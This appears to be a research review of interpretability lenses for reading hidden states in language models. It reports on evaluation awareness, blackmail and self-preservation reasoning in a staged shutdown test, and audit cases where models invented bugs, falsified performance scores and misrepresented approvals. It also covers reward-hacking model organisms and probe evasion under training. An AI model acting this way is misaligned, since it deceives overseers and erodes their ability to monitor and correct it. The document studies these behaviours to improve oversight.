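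Yauw and colleagues found that the peaks also depend on a setting called the kernel width, which controls how close two states must be to count as similar. On logic problems, 41.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions had at least one peak at the narrowest setting, none did at the next two, and 60.5% did at the widest. On maths and code, most peaks fell on punctuation and spaces at narrow settings, and on words such as "So" and "Let" at wide ones. The link between peaks and words of reflection therefore depends partly on the kernel width researchers choose.

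The peaks also moved when a model solved the same problem again. Over three attempts at each maths problem, only 9% to 28% of the peak tokens, depending on the model, were among the peaks in all three attempts. Between 63% and 94% of peaks were also deep-thinking tokens, but much of this overlap would occur by chance because deep-thinking tokens were common.

### Reading models that reason in vectors

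Some experimental models don't write their intermediate steps as text. Coconut and CODI, two methods for training such models, feed the last hidden state $h_t$ back in as the next input:

$$e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged, and in CODI, $g$ is a small network. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to writing tokens. The model doesn't have to reduce each intermediate result to one token, but these steps leave no text to read.

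Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models of both kinds from GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six reasoning vectors. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without any vectors, so reading the vectors would reveal little about how the models reached those answers. On arithmetic, the models needed some of the vectors.

One problem asked how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to a Coconut model's vectors, "30", "40" and "70" ranked first at successive points. They also searched the top ten tokens for complete solutions. Depending on the model, they found one for 65% to 93% of the problems it answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those it answered incorrectly. The best of five solutions taken from other problems matched 2% to 8% of the time.

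For these figures, the search could take the numbers being combined from the question. When it could not, it found complete solutions in 8% to 17% of correct answers for three of the four models, whose vectors mostly contained results. The researchers also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, every step passed all three of these checks in 67% of correct answers. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model uses the decoded results.

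Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show why this caution matters. They built a control with Coconut's training schedule but replaced the vectors with learned tokens that carry nothing over from the previous step. Correct intermediate results appeared in the control's readouts more often than in CODI's. The researchers then removed the vectors, or the control's extra tokens, from models based on GPT-2 small:

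| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with learned tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The control had more readable results than CODI but lost much less accuracy, so readability is a poor guide to how much a model needs its intermediate steps. The last model's accuracy improved, but its vectors still influenced its answers when they were present. Copying all of them from one problem into a run on another moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer.

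The readings may also fail on longer chains. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the logit lens to look for intermediate values in CODI's vectors while the model applies a series of polynomials. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the paper finds that such models encode these values in tasks with fewer than three steps.

### Reading models that repeat their layers

Looped transformers do extra reasoning without writing it out, by running the same layers several times before writing a token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* applies the lens to two of these models, with a nearby state as the target instead of the final one.

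One of the models, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. For a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the readouts contained "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. A lens fitted across the boundary between loops no longer showed "Italy", although the concept was present on both sides. Ouro is trained to predict the next token from the state at the end of each loop, so it seems to turn its results into a form close to words and then rebuild the concept in the next loop.

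The other model, Huginn-0125, runs the same block of four layers repeatedly, 16 times in these tests. When a question asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lenses together showed "Tokyo" from the second or third repetition to the last, although each lens could read only the one or two repetitions before its target. Huginn also receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition. When the researchers cut off this input halfway through, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000. The model therefore appears to keep recomputing the answer from the prompt, which the readouts alone couldn't have shown.

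Training may have made all these models' states easier to read. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and Ouro learned to predict words after every loop. Huginn was not trained to predict words after every loop, but the number of loops varied during training, so states from many depths had to produce words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that reading vectors as tokens may not work on models with weaker ties to language, such as those that learn to reason in vectors during their initial training.

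## Can the readings reveal hidden aims or awareness of being tested?

A model can recognise a test without this appearing in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer who counted only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

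A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test looks safer than it is. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied the Jacobian lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests, looking for signs of deception and signs that the model had recognised the test without saying so.

### A staged blackmail scenario

In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of the same executive's plan to shut it down that day. The researchers read the hidden states before the model had written anything:

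| Position | Words in the readouts |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "compromise", "scandal" |
| End of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| Announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "preservation" |
| Timestamp showing that little time is left | "destruction", "death" |
| Last position before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "murder", "solution" |

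A model might represent many of these alarming words merely because it understood the plot. Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs on six versions of the scenario, so using "leverage" and "threatening" to predict blackmail would have produced false alarms.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the scenario as artificial.

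### Does recognising the test prevent the blackmail?

To find out, the researchers collected words such as "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock" that had reached the top 20 in at least one of the six versions. They ablated the lens vectors for these words at every position in the workspace layers, then ran each version 30 times.

| | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
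| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The intact model usually began by calling the situation a test of its ethics. After the ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, and in 7% of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most other runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test is only part of the reason for the good behaviour.

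Neel Nanda offers a more mundane explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which is that ablating the vector for "test" also makes the model less likely to write the word. A model that has written "this is a test" will probably act as if it is being tested, so suppressing the word could change its behaviour even if it still recognised the test. He suspects that banning these words from the output would also have greatly reduced how often the model said it was being tested.

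Nanda still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. The 71% figure implies about 52 such runs. If leaving out the words were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, we'd expect about four attempts in those runs, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. However, the runs that didn't mention a test may mainly be ones where the model had already found another reason to refuse. Banning the words while leaving the hidden states alone would be a fairer comparison.

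Other evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card (the safety report published with a model), quotes an earlier Anthropic finding that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. But at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured did shift its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

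One study examined agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, the reverse of what we'd expect from models that behave well only when watched. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. If this holds more widely, we can infer little about a model's behaviour from the word "test" in a readout unless we also know what the model thinks the test is about.

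The effect can also change between successive models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added a line to a coding environment identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

### Invented search results and an invented bug

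The lens can also suggest why a model did something strange. In one of Anthropic's audits, another AI system, the auditor, played the user and told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored these results in its answer and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability.

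The readouts within the made-up results contained many words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which would explain why it left them out. When the user asked whether it had seen them, the readouts at the question mark contained "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

Nanda is very impressed by this case because he wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript. But the words are evidence only of what the model represented, and they don't explain why it went on to invent other results. Intervening on "injection" could show whether that was why the model left the results out.

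Four more cases come from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the model did | Words in the readouts |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a kernel bug, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where it changed course, then "fake" at the verb "add" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation" as it typed the false values, and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit |
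| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without saying so | "hiding" as it called the tool, then "secret" after the wrong output |
| Presented its own subagent's approval as a human's | "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, then "unsafe" as it acted |

In the first case, "fake" appeared in the readouts before the model wrote any word related to deception. A monitor reading hidden states could therefore have raised an alarm slightly earlier than one reading the text.

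Some of the other words are weaker evidence. "Kernel panic" is the ordinary name for a crash in the core of an operating system, so "panic" might be a technical term here rather than a reaction to failure. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it can't have referred to the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the instructions, which described the tool calls as private.

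The word "fake" refers to something different in almost every case: the whole scenario in the blackmail test, the search results in the second case, and the model's own work in the kernel case. An automatic count of the word would not distinguish a model that had noticed a deception from a model that was committing one.

The researchers picked these cases and read them by hand, so the cases don't show how often the same words appear in harmless transcripts. Nanda considers the Opus 4.6 examples only circumstantial evidence that the lens could help monitor for deception.

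### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two model organisms. The first had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. Its training had three stages:

1. It read synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks.
2. It practised on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, learned to cheat on many of them, and began to misbehave in other ways too.
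3. It went through safety training, which made it behave well in chat but left some of the misbehaviour in longer coding tasks.

The researchers compared the model after each training stage with a version that had been through none of them. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the readout's top ten at the start of the response. When the request was for a function that checks credit card numbers, the comparison model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of all three trained versions contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately", although the request gave the model no test to cheat on.

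The signal was strongest when the researchers made the response start with "I". It was already substantial after the first stage, before the model had practised cheating, so the words may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive. But the signal also changed with the model's behaviour, growing when the model learned to cheat and shrinking after safety training. Nanda isn't particularly impressed, because he suspects that this kind of broad misalignment has a prominent direction that is easy to find.

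The second model tried to please reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training, while hiding this aim from users. Its developers had trained it to believe that these systems have biases it could exploit, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers asked it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", questions about itself, and requests that could trigger a bias, such as one for banana bread.

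"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt, most often on prompts that could trigger a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the secret aim. The logit lens didn't show either word at the same positions in the trained model, so detecting them is one of the clearest practical advantages of the Jacobian lens.

Many researchers had needed a good deal of time to discover this model's aim, and Nanda is very impressed that two words in a readout, "reward" and "bias", point towards it. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among the top tokens at these positions, most of which were ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

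### Reading what fine-tuning added

An auditor who has the model from before and after a piece of training can look at the difference between the two. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method for this called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on the same 10,000 ordinary texts, takes the hidden states from the middle layer, and averages the difference at each of the first five positions $j$:

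$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big]$$

The method then reads $\bar\delta_j$ as tokens, using the logit lens or Patchscopes. It also steers the fine-tuned model with $\bar\delta_j$ to see what the model writes.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for "tax" and the second for "cat". On a text about tax, the original model has the state (5, 1) and a version fine-tuned on cats has (5, 1.3). A lens applied to either state shows "tax" first, but a lens applied to the difference between them, (0, 0.3), shows only "cat".

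One of the models tested was trained only on number sequences, which were generated in a way that gave it a preference for cats. On unrelated web text, the ten highest-ranked tokens for its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top ten included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the organism type and the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens were relevant to the training. The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second agent could only chat with the models.

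| Agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad aim | Found most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cats, a model can improve its predictions by representing cats all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's state along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, so the constant signal had been making those two models' predictions worse there.

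Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of ordinary and fine-tuning texts, the agents no longer identified the aims reliably. Mixing in ordinary texts also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the intended false facts less firmly. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

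Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that pick up an aim during ordinary training. This warning also applies to Anthropic's reward-hacking model, because the first stage of its training used synthetic documents on one subject. Success on such models shows that a lens can detect a hidden aim that is represented almost constantly. An aim acquired from a small part of a large and varied training set might be represented much more weakly.

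### Scoring awareness of a test

Reading transcripts by hand is too slow for routine monitoring, so Gurnee and colleagues also reduced each readout to a single score for evaluation awareness. It compares the lens's probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for a set $C$ of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar":

$$s=\tfrac12\big[\log p(\text{fictional})+\log p(\text{simulation})\big]-\tfrac1{100}\sum_{w\in C}\log p(w)$$

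The score is averaged over the workspace layers. Subtracting the unrelated words removes changes that affect all words alike.

The researchers first compared the lens score with natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in prose. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 readings from audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unstated awareness. On these and 594 others, the lens score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance.

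That is good agreement, but the scores wouldn't make a precise alarm, because only 0.2% of positions were flagged. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the 594 positions are typical, a threshold that caught half of the 198 flagged positions would also catch about 6,500 others. Some of those might be cases that the autoencoder missed, since neither method provides the true answer.

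Three further checks don't depend on the autoencoder's labels:

- Steering the model towards "test" raised the score on all six sets of evaluations, and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it.
- Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets tried, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.
- Of 16 kinds of evaluation, 12 scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than its internal chat conversations.

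The last result has a weakness, since it doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the other six evaluations as tests or the two words failed to detect that it had. "Fictional" can also score highly in a real conversation about a novel. Gurnee and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and expect it to work better with more words and another model checking the context. Nanda says a positive reading during an evaluation would moderately raise his estimate that the model had recognised the test.

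An independent test gave less encouraging results. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about models that add the sign "§" to an answer when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of tests from its written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The researchers then used the sign to label whether the model took each prompt to be an evaluation. When the instructions said the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in under 1% of answers on every set of prompts where they tried this.

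The researchers read the hidden states just before the model began to reason, and used the lens to predict whether the sign would appear:

| Prompts | AUC with Anthropic's scoring | AUC with a longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| Real user requests (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

On the last set, both versions were close to chance. The longer list was the best of 22 scoring methods, so its results are probably somewhat inflated. Other tools did no better overall. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661, and the best activation oracle readout had 0.632.

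The comparison puts the lens at somewhat of a disadvantage because the researchers fitted it on the original Qwen model rather than the trained one. The sign is also an imperfect label. It appears mostly when the prompt is formatted like an exam question, so it was in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. In agentic tasks it was rare even when the model was told it was being evaluated. The experiment therefore can't show how well the lens would detect awareness in a scenario like the blackmail one.

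### An auditing agent with a lens

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated investigator based on Opus 4.6. It received six transcripts from the same model and 18 claims about what the model had represented, for example, that it had planned a rhyme. The investigator could request the top 25 tokens at any position in one layer. Another model graded its verdict on each claim from 0 to 10, with half the points for the right answer and half for the evidence.

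With the lens, the investigator did about as well as with a natural language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, and modestly better overall than with a sparse autoencoder. It did much worse on the other two:

- One transcript showed a model being rewarded for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The lens scored 4.5 and the autoencoder 10.0. The lens showed "reward", but one claim was that the model knew its answer had achieved a hidden goal, which is hard to establish from single words.
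- In the other, the model answered a despairing English message in Russian. The lens scored 6.0 and the autoencoder 9.9. According to the autoencoder, the model had represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The lens showed no words about Russia at those positions.

The correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder study, which gives the autoencoder an advantage. If the autoencoder had been wrong about the early Russian cue, a correct answer from the lens would have been marked wrong. The investigator also received the claims in advance, so the test measures how well it checks them, not whether it would have come up with them itself. All three versions had an interpretability tool, so the test doesn't show how much the tools added compared with the transcript alone.

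Even so, Nanda finds the results exciting because the lens takes far fewer resources to build than the autoencoder. He expects it to be most useful at the start of an investigation, for suggesting explanations that other methods can test.

### What Anthropic's reports have used

Anthropic has continued to rely on autoencoders in its published audits. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator equipped with one, as does the earlier card for Opus 5. The newer card's investigator mostly examined transcripts that came from an early version of the model and that other monitoring had flagged as concerning.

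In one case, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and said that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. It couldn't run code in that session, so the transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the model as inventing the experiment, which suggests that it wasn't simply mistaken. In another case, the model supported a simulated user through many months of conversation and behaved well. The descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. Anthropic doesn't regard any of the patterns it found as a sign of significant misalignment.

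In Anthropic's next report, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the report gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount good audit results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

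### Why a clean readout doesn't clear a model

A clean readout can be misleading, as it was for the reward-hacking model. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no deception words at any stage of training. An auditor who tested the model only on such prompts would have found nothing, although it still misbehaved on coding tasks.

A harmful behaviour could also run without using the J-space. Claude breaks lines at the right width without any numbers appearing in the readouts, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a bad habit might become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. The lens may also miss a plan that has no single-token name or that appears in early layers, which it reads poorly. Gurnee and colleagues say they aren't comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is enough.

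The more often the lens detects hidden aims, the more a clean readout should reassure us. Suppose that 10% of transcripts involve a hidden aim, and that the lens shows warning words in 10% of the harmless ones. If it also shows them in 60% of the transcripts with a hidden aim, a clean readout lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to about 5%. If it shows them in only 20%, the probability falls to 9%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for models that acquired a hidden aim by accident, because researchers would need another way to identify those models first.

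## Does training change the words a model holds silently?

Some of the words that revealed a hidden aim, such as "secretly" and "reward", came from training that researchers designed to make a model misbehave. Ordinary post-training changes the readouts too. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model and found that the finished model often represents the assistant's reaction while it is still reading the user's message.

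### Reacting before the reply

In one prompt, a user mentions having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and says that the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is", well before the user asked for anything:

| Dose | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "safely", "safe", "maximum" |
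| 8,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

A base model has to predict the rest of the user's sentence, and its readout is consistent with that task. A post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's words, so the researchers suspect it uses the token positions in the user's sentence to prepare its reply.

The researchers checked this on three small sets of prompts. In ten prompts, the user described something hazardous without realising it. In nine, the user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, and in seven, the user asked the model to think of an answer but not reveal it yet. The researchers searched the readouts for words such as "toxic" or "grief", or for the answer the model eventually gave. During the reply, these words were at the top of the readouts in both the base model and the post-trained model. During the user's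 message, they were at or near the top in the post-trained model but usually not in the base model.

The two models gave similar replies, so the base model can produce the same reactions. It may even have recognised the overdose at the token "is" and stored that in a form the lens doesn't show.

Post-training also seems to make Claude the model's default character. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to speak as one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the readouts. They didn't when it spoke as Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model treats other characters as departures from its usual self. The blog post *No Space Like J-Space* questions this conclusion, because the assistant could also be a role that the model has practised so much it no longer labels it.

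### Objections the model doesn't voice

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. When it clearly preferred one, they started its reply with the other. Right after that option, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the readouts. It was much weaker when they started the reply with the preferred option, and much weaker in the base model.

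The text contained almost no sign of this. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it disliked, and in 11% it ended its reply there. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say it had no preferences.

"BUT" might mean that the model was getting ready to contradict the statement. If so, it should have been strongest where the model did contradict it. To test this, the researchers started other replies with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person it was for. The model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case, and argued for the error only 3% of the time. Words such as "false" and "despite" were common in these readouts, but "BUT" was much weaker.

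Calling the "but" a silent objection still goes a little beyond the evidence. Arguing for a less preferred option may take more concessions to the other side, and "but" is the obvious word for introducing them. Ablating the lens vector for "but" and checking how the argument changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

A third comparison used the instruction not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, which usually fails. The researchers tried 40 concepts, and nearly all of them reached the top five in both models. When the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, the post-trained model's readouts contained "bridge" and also "damn". Across all 40, the share of trials with such words in the top five was:

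| Words in the readouts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

None of these words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model notices its own failure. They call this more speculative than their other interpretations, because the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Distinguishing the two explanations would require trials in which the model succeeds in keeping the concept out, and these prompts produced hardly any. Dehaene and Naccache compare the words to error monitoring in people, which they regard as part of consciousness, but that comparison also depends on evidence from successful trials.

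### Training on a reflection that the test leaves out

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say when asked should change how it reasons when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start on each one, and cut it off at a random turn.
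2. They added a question asking it to reflect, for example on what the most honest next step would be.
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The model then wrote two to four paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflection after seeing only the unfinished task and the question.
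5. They tested it on other tasks without the question.

In one training example, the model had silenced a failing test by replacing working code with a line that just returned "False". The reflection identified this as deceptive, but the training never included a corrected version of the code.

If $c$ is the unfinished task, $q$ the question and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the tokens of the reflection, training minimises

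$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(r_i\mid c,q,r_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the reflection, so training doesn't directly reward or penalise what the model did in the task. But the reflection draws on the model's hidden states from the task, so training can change those states too, through pre-caching. The altered states would still be there when the test leaves out the question, and could affect what the model does next.

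The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and inserted one itself. The model had to write a short progress report. The second test used 100 role-plays in which the instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as a legal assistant who exaggerates risks to increase fees. A user then asked an innocent question. Another model graded the answers from 0 (open disclosure) to 1 (full deception).

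After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts for these prompts, before the model had written anything. The researchers ablated the lens vectors for the words of this kind that had increased most, 176 of them in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Test | Model | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on an invented bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
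| | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-plays with a hidden aim | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, almost all of the improvement depended on these vectors. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this remaining benefit depends on other words in the J-space or on changes the lens doesn't capture.

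In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda calls the method very cool but doesn't consider it much evidence for the Anthropic paper's main claims, because various theories of how language models work could have motivated it. This seems right about the improvement in honesty, since a model that has learned to write thousands of principled reflections might become more honest under almost any theory.

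The ablation is more specific to the J-space but, as in the blackmail test, it may simply make words such as "honestly" and "truth" harder to write. It doesn't make every report less honest, since the original model's score in the first test didn't change. But the trained model had improved mainly by admitting outright that it had invented the bug, and such admissions may depend on those words more than the original model's vaguer reports did. So the first test is moderate evidence that what a model would say affects how it reasons silently, and the second adds only a little.

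*Inoculate or Reflect* reports a side effect in a small independent test of the method, adapted to Qwen3-8B. Earlier fine-tuning had made the model praise users' answers to arithmetic problems. The model agreed with wrong answers 52.23% of the time before the reflection training and 1.78% afterwards, but it then also disputed 54.3% of correct answers, compared with 13.2% for the untrained model. It had apparently learned to disagree more than it had learned to check the answers. Anthropic's two tests couldn't have revealed a similar problem, because every case in them contained something to disclose.

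The new habit was fairly robust, though. When instructed always to agree, the model accepted wrong answers 37.4% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a model trained by inoculation prompting, in which prompts explicitly request the bad behaviour during training but not during testing. The experiment covered one model, one training run and one kind of problem, and it didn't use a lens.

### Could training make the readings less informative?

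Reflection training targets what the model writes when asked, never a readout. *No Space Like J-Space* warns that this training could still make readouts less reliable. The easiest way for a model to produce good reflections is to think along the same lines, but under enough training pressure it might learn to produce them without that thinking. The word "honestly" in a readout would then be much weaker evidence of honest reasoning.

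Training directly on internal readings carries a more obvious risk, which researchers have mostly studied with probes. The usual approach adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective $\mathcal R$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal R(\theta)+\lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

Here $\omega$ grows with the probe's score for the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe three ways in which the score can stop tracking the concept. Suppose a layer has two numbers and the probe reads "harmful" from the first:

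- **The concept moves.** The model now stores it in the second number, where a new probe could find it.
- **The concept disappears from the layer.** No probe can find it there, although another layer may still represent it.
- **The concept takes a nonlinear form.** The first number is now 2 or −2 for harmful texts and 1 or −1 for harmless ones, each equally often. Ranking texts by this number does no better than chance, but squaring it separates them perfectly.

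A token's score in a lens is also a dot product, apart from the rescaling, so a lens could miss the third form too.

Fel and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that, in most settings, a new linear probe could still recover the concept after training. The original probe also stayed largely reliable if training used its score only as a reward. It became much less reliable when training also backpropagated gradients through the score, because the model could then lower the score by rearranging its hidden states.

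*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of evasion in two models that readily answered harmful requests. Training against a fixed probe lowered the probe's score, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

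Fel and colleagues later got better results in the same setting by having a frozen copy of the original model read the new model's text. The new model can't improve its score just by rearranging its hidden states, because the score depends only on what it writes.

These results are less reassuring for a lens than for a probe. Researchers refit a probe using labelled examples, so it can find a concept even if the concept's direction has changed. A refitted lens finds only directions that make the model output a word. If training moved "harmful" to a direction that no longer led the model to output that word, a new probe could find it but a new lens would not. Nanda has a similar concern about models trained heavily to reason in vectors.

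The lens provides a little direct evidence. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) found that preference training taught a model with half a billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, while the lens's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones fell to chance. In Claude, by contrast, post-training added "unsafe" to the readout for the painkiller prompt. A change in the number of danger words after training is therefore a poor measure of whether the model has become better or worse at recognising danger.
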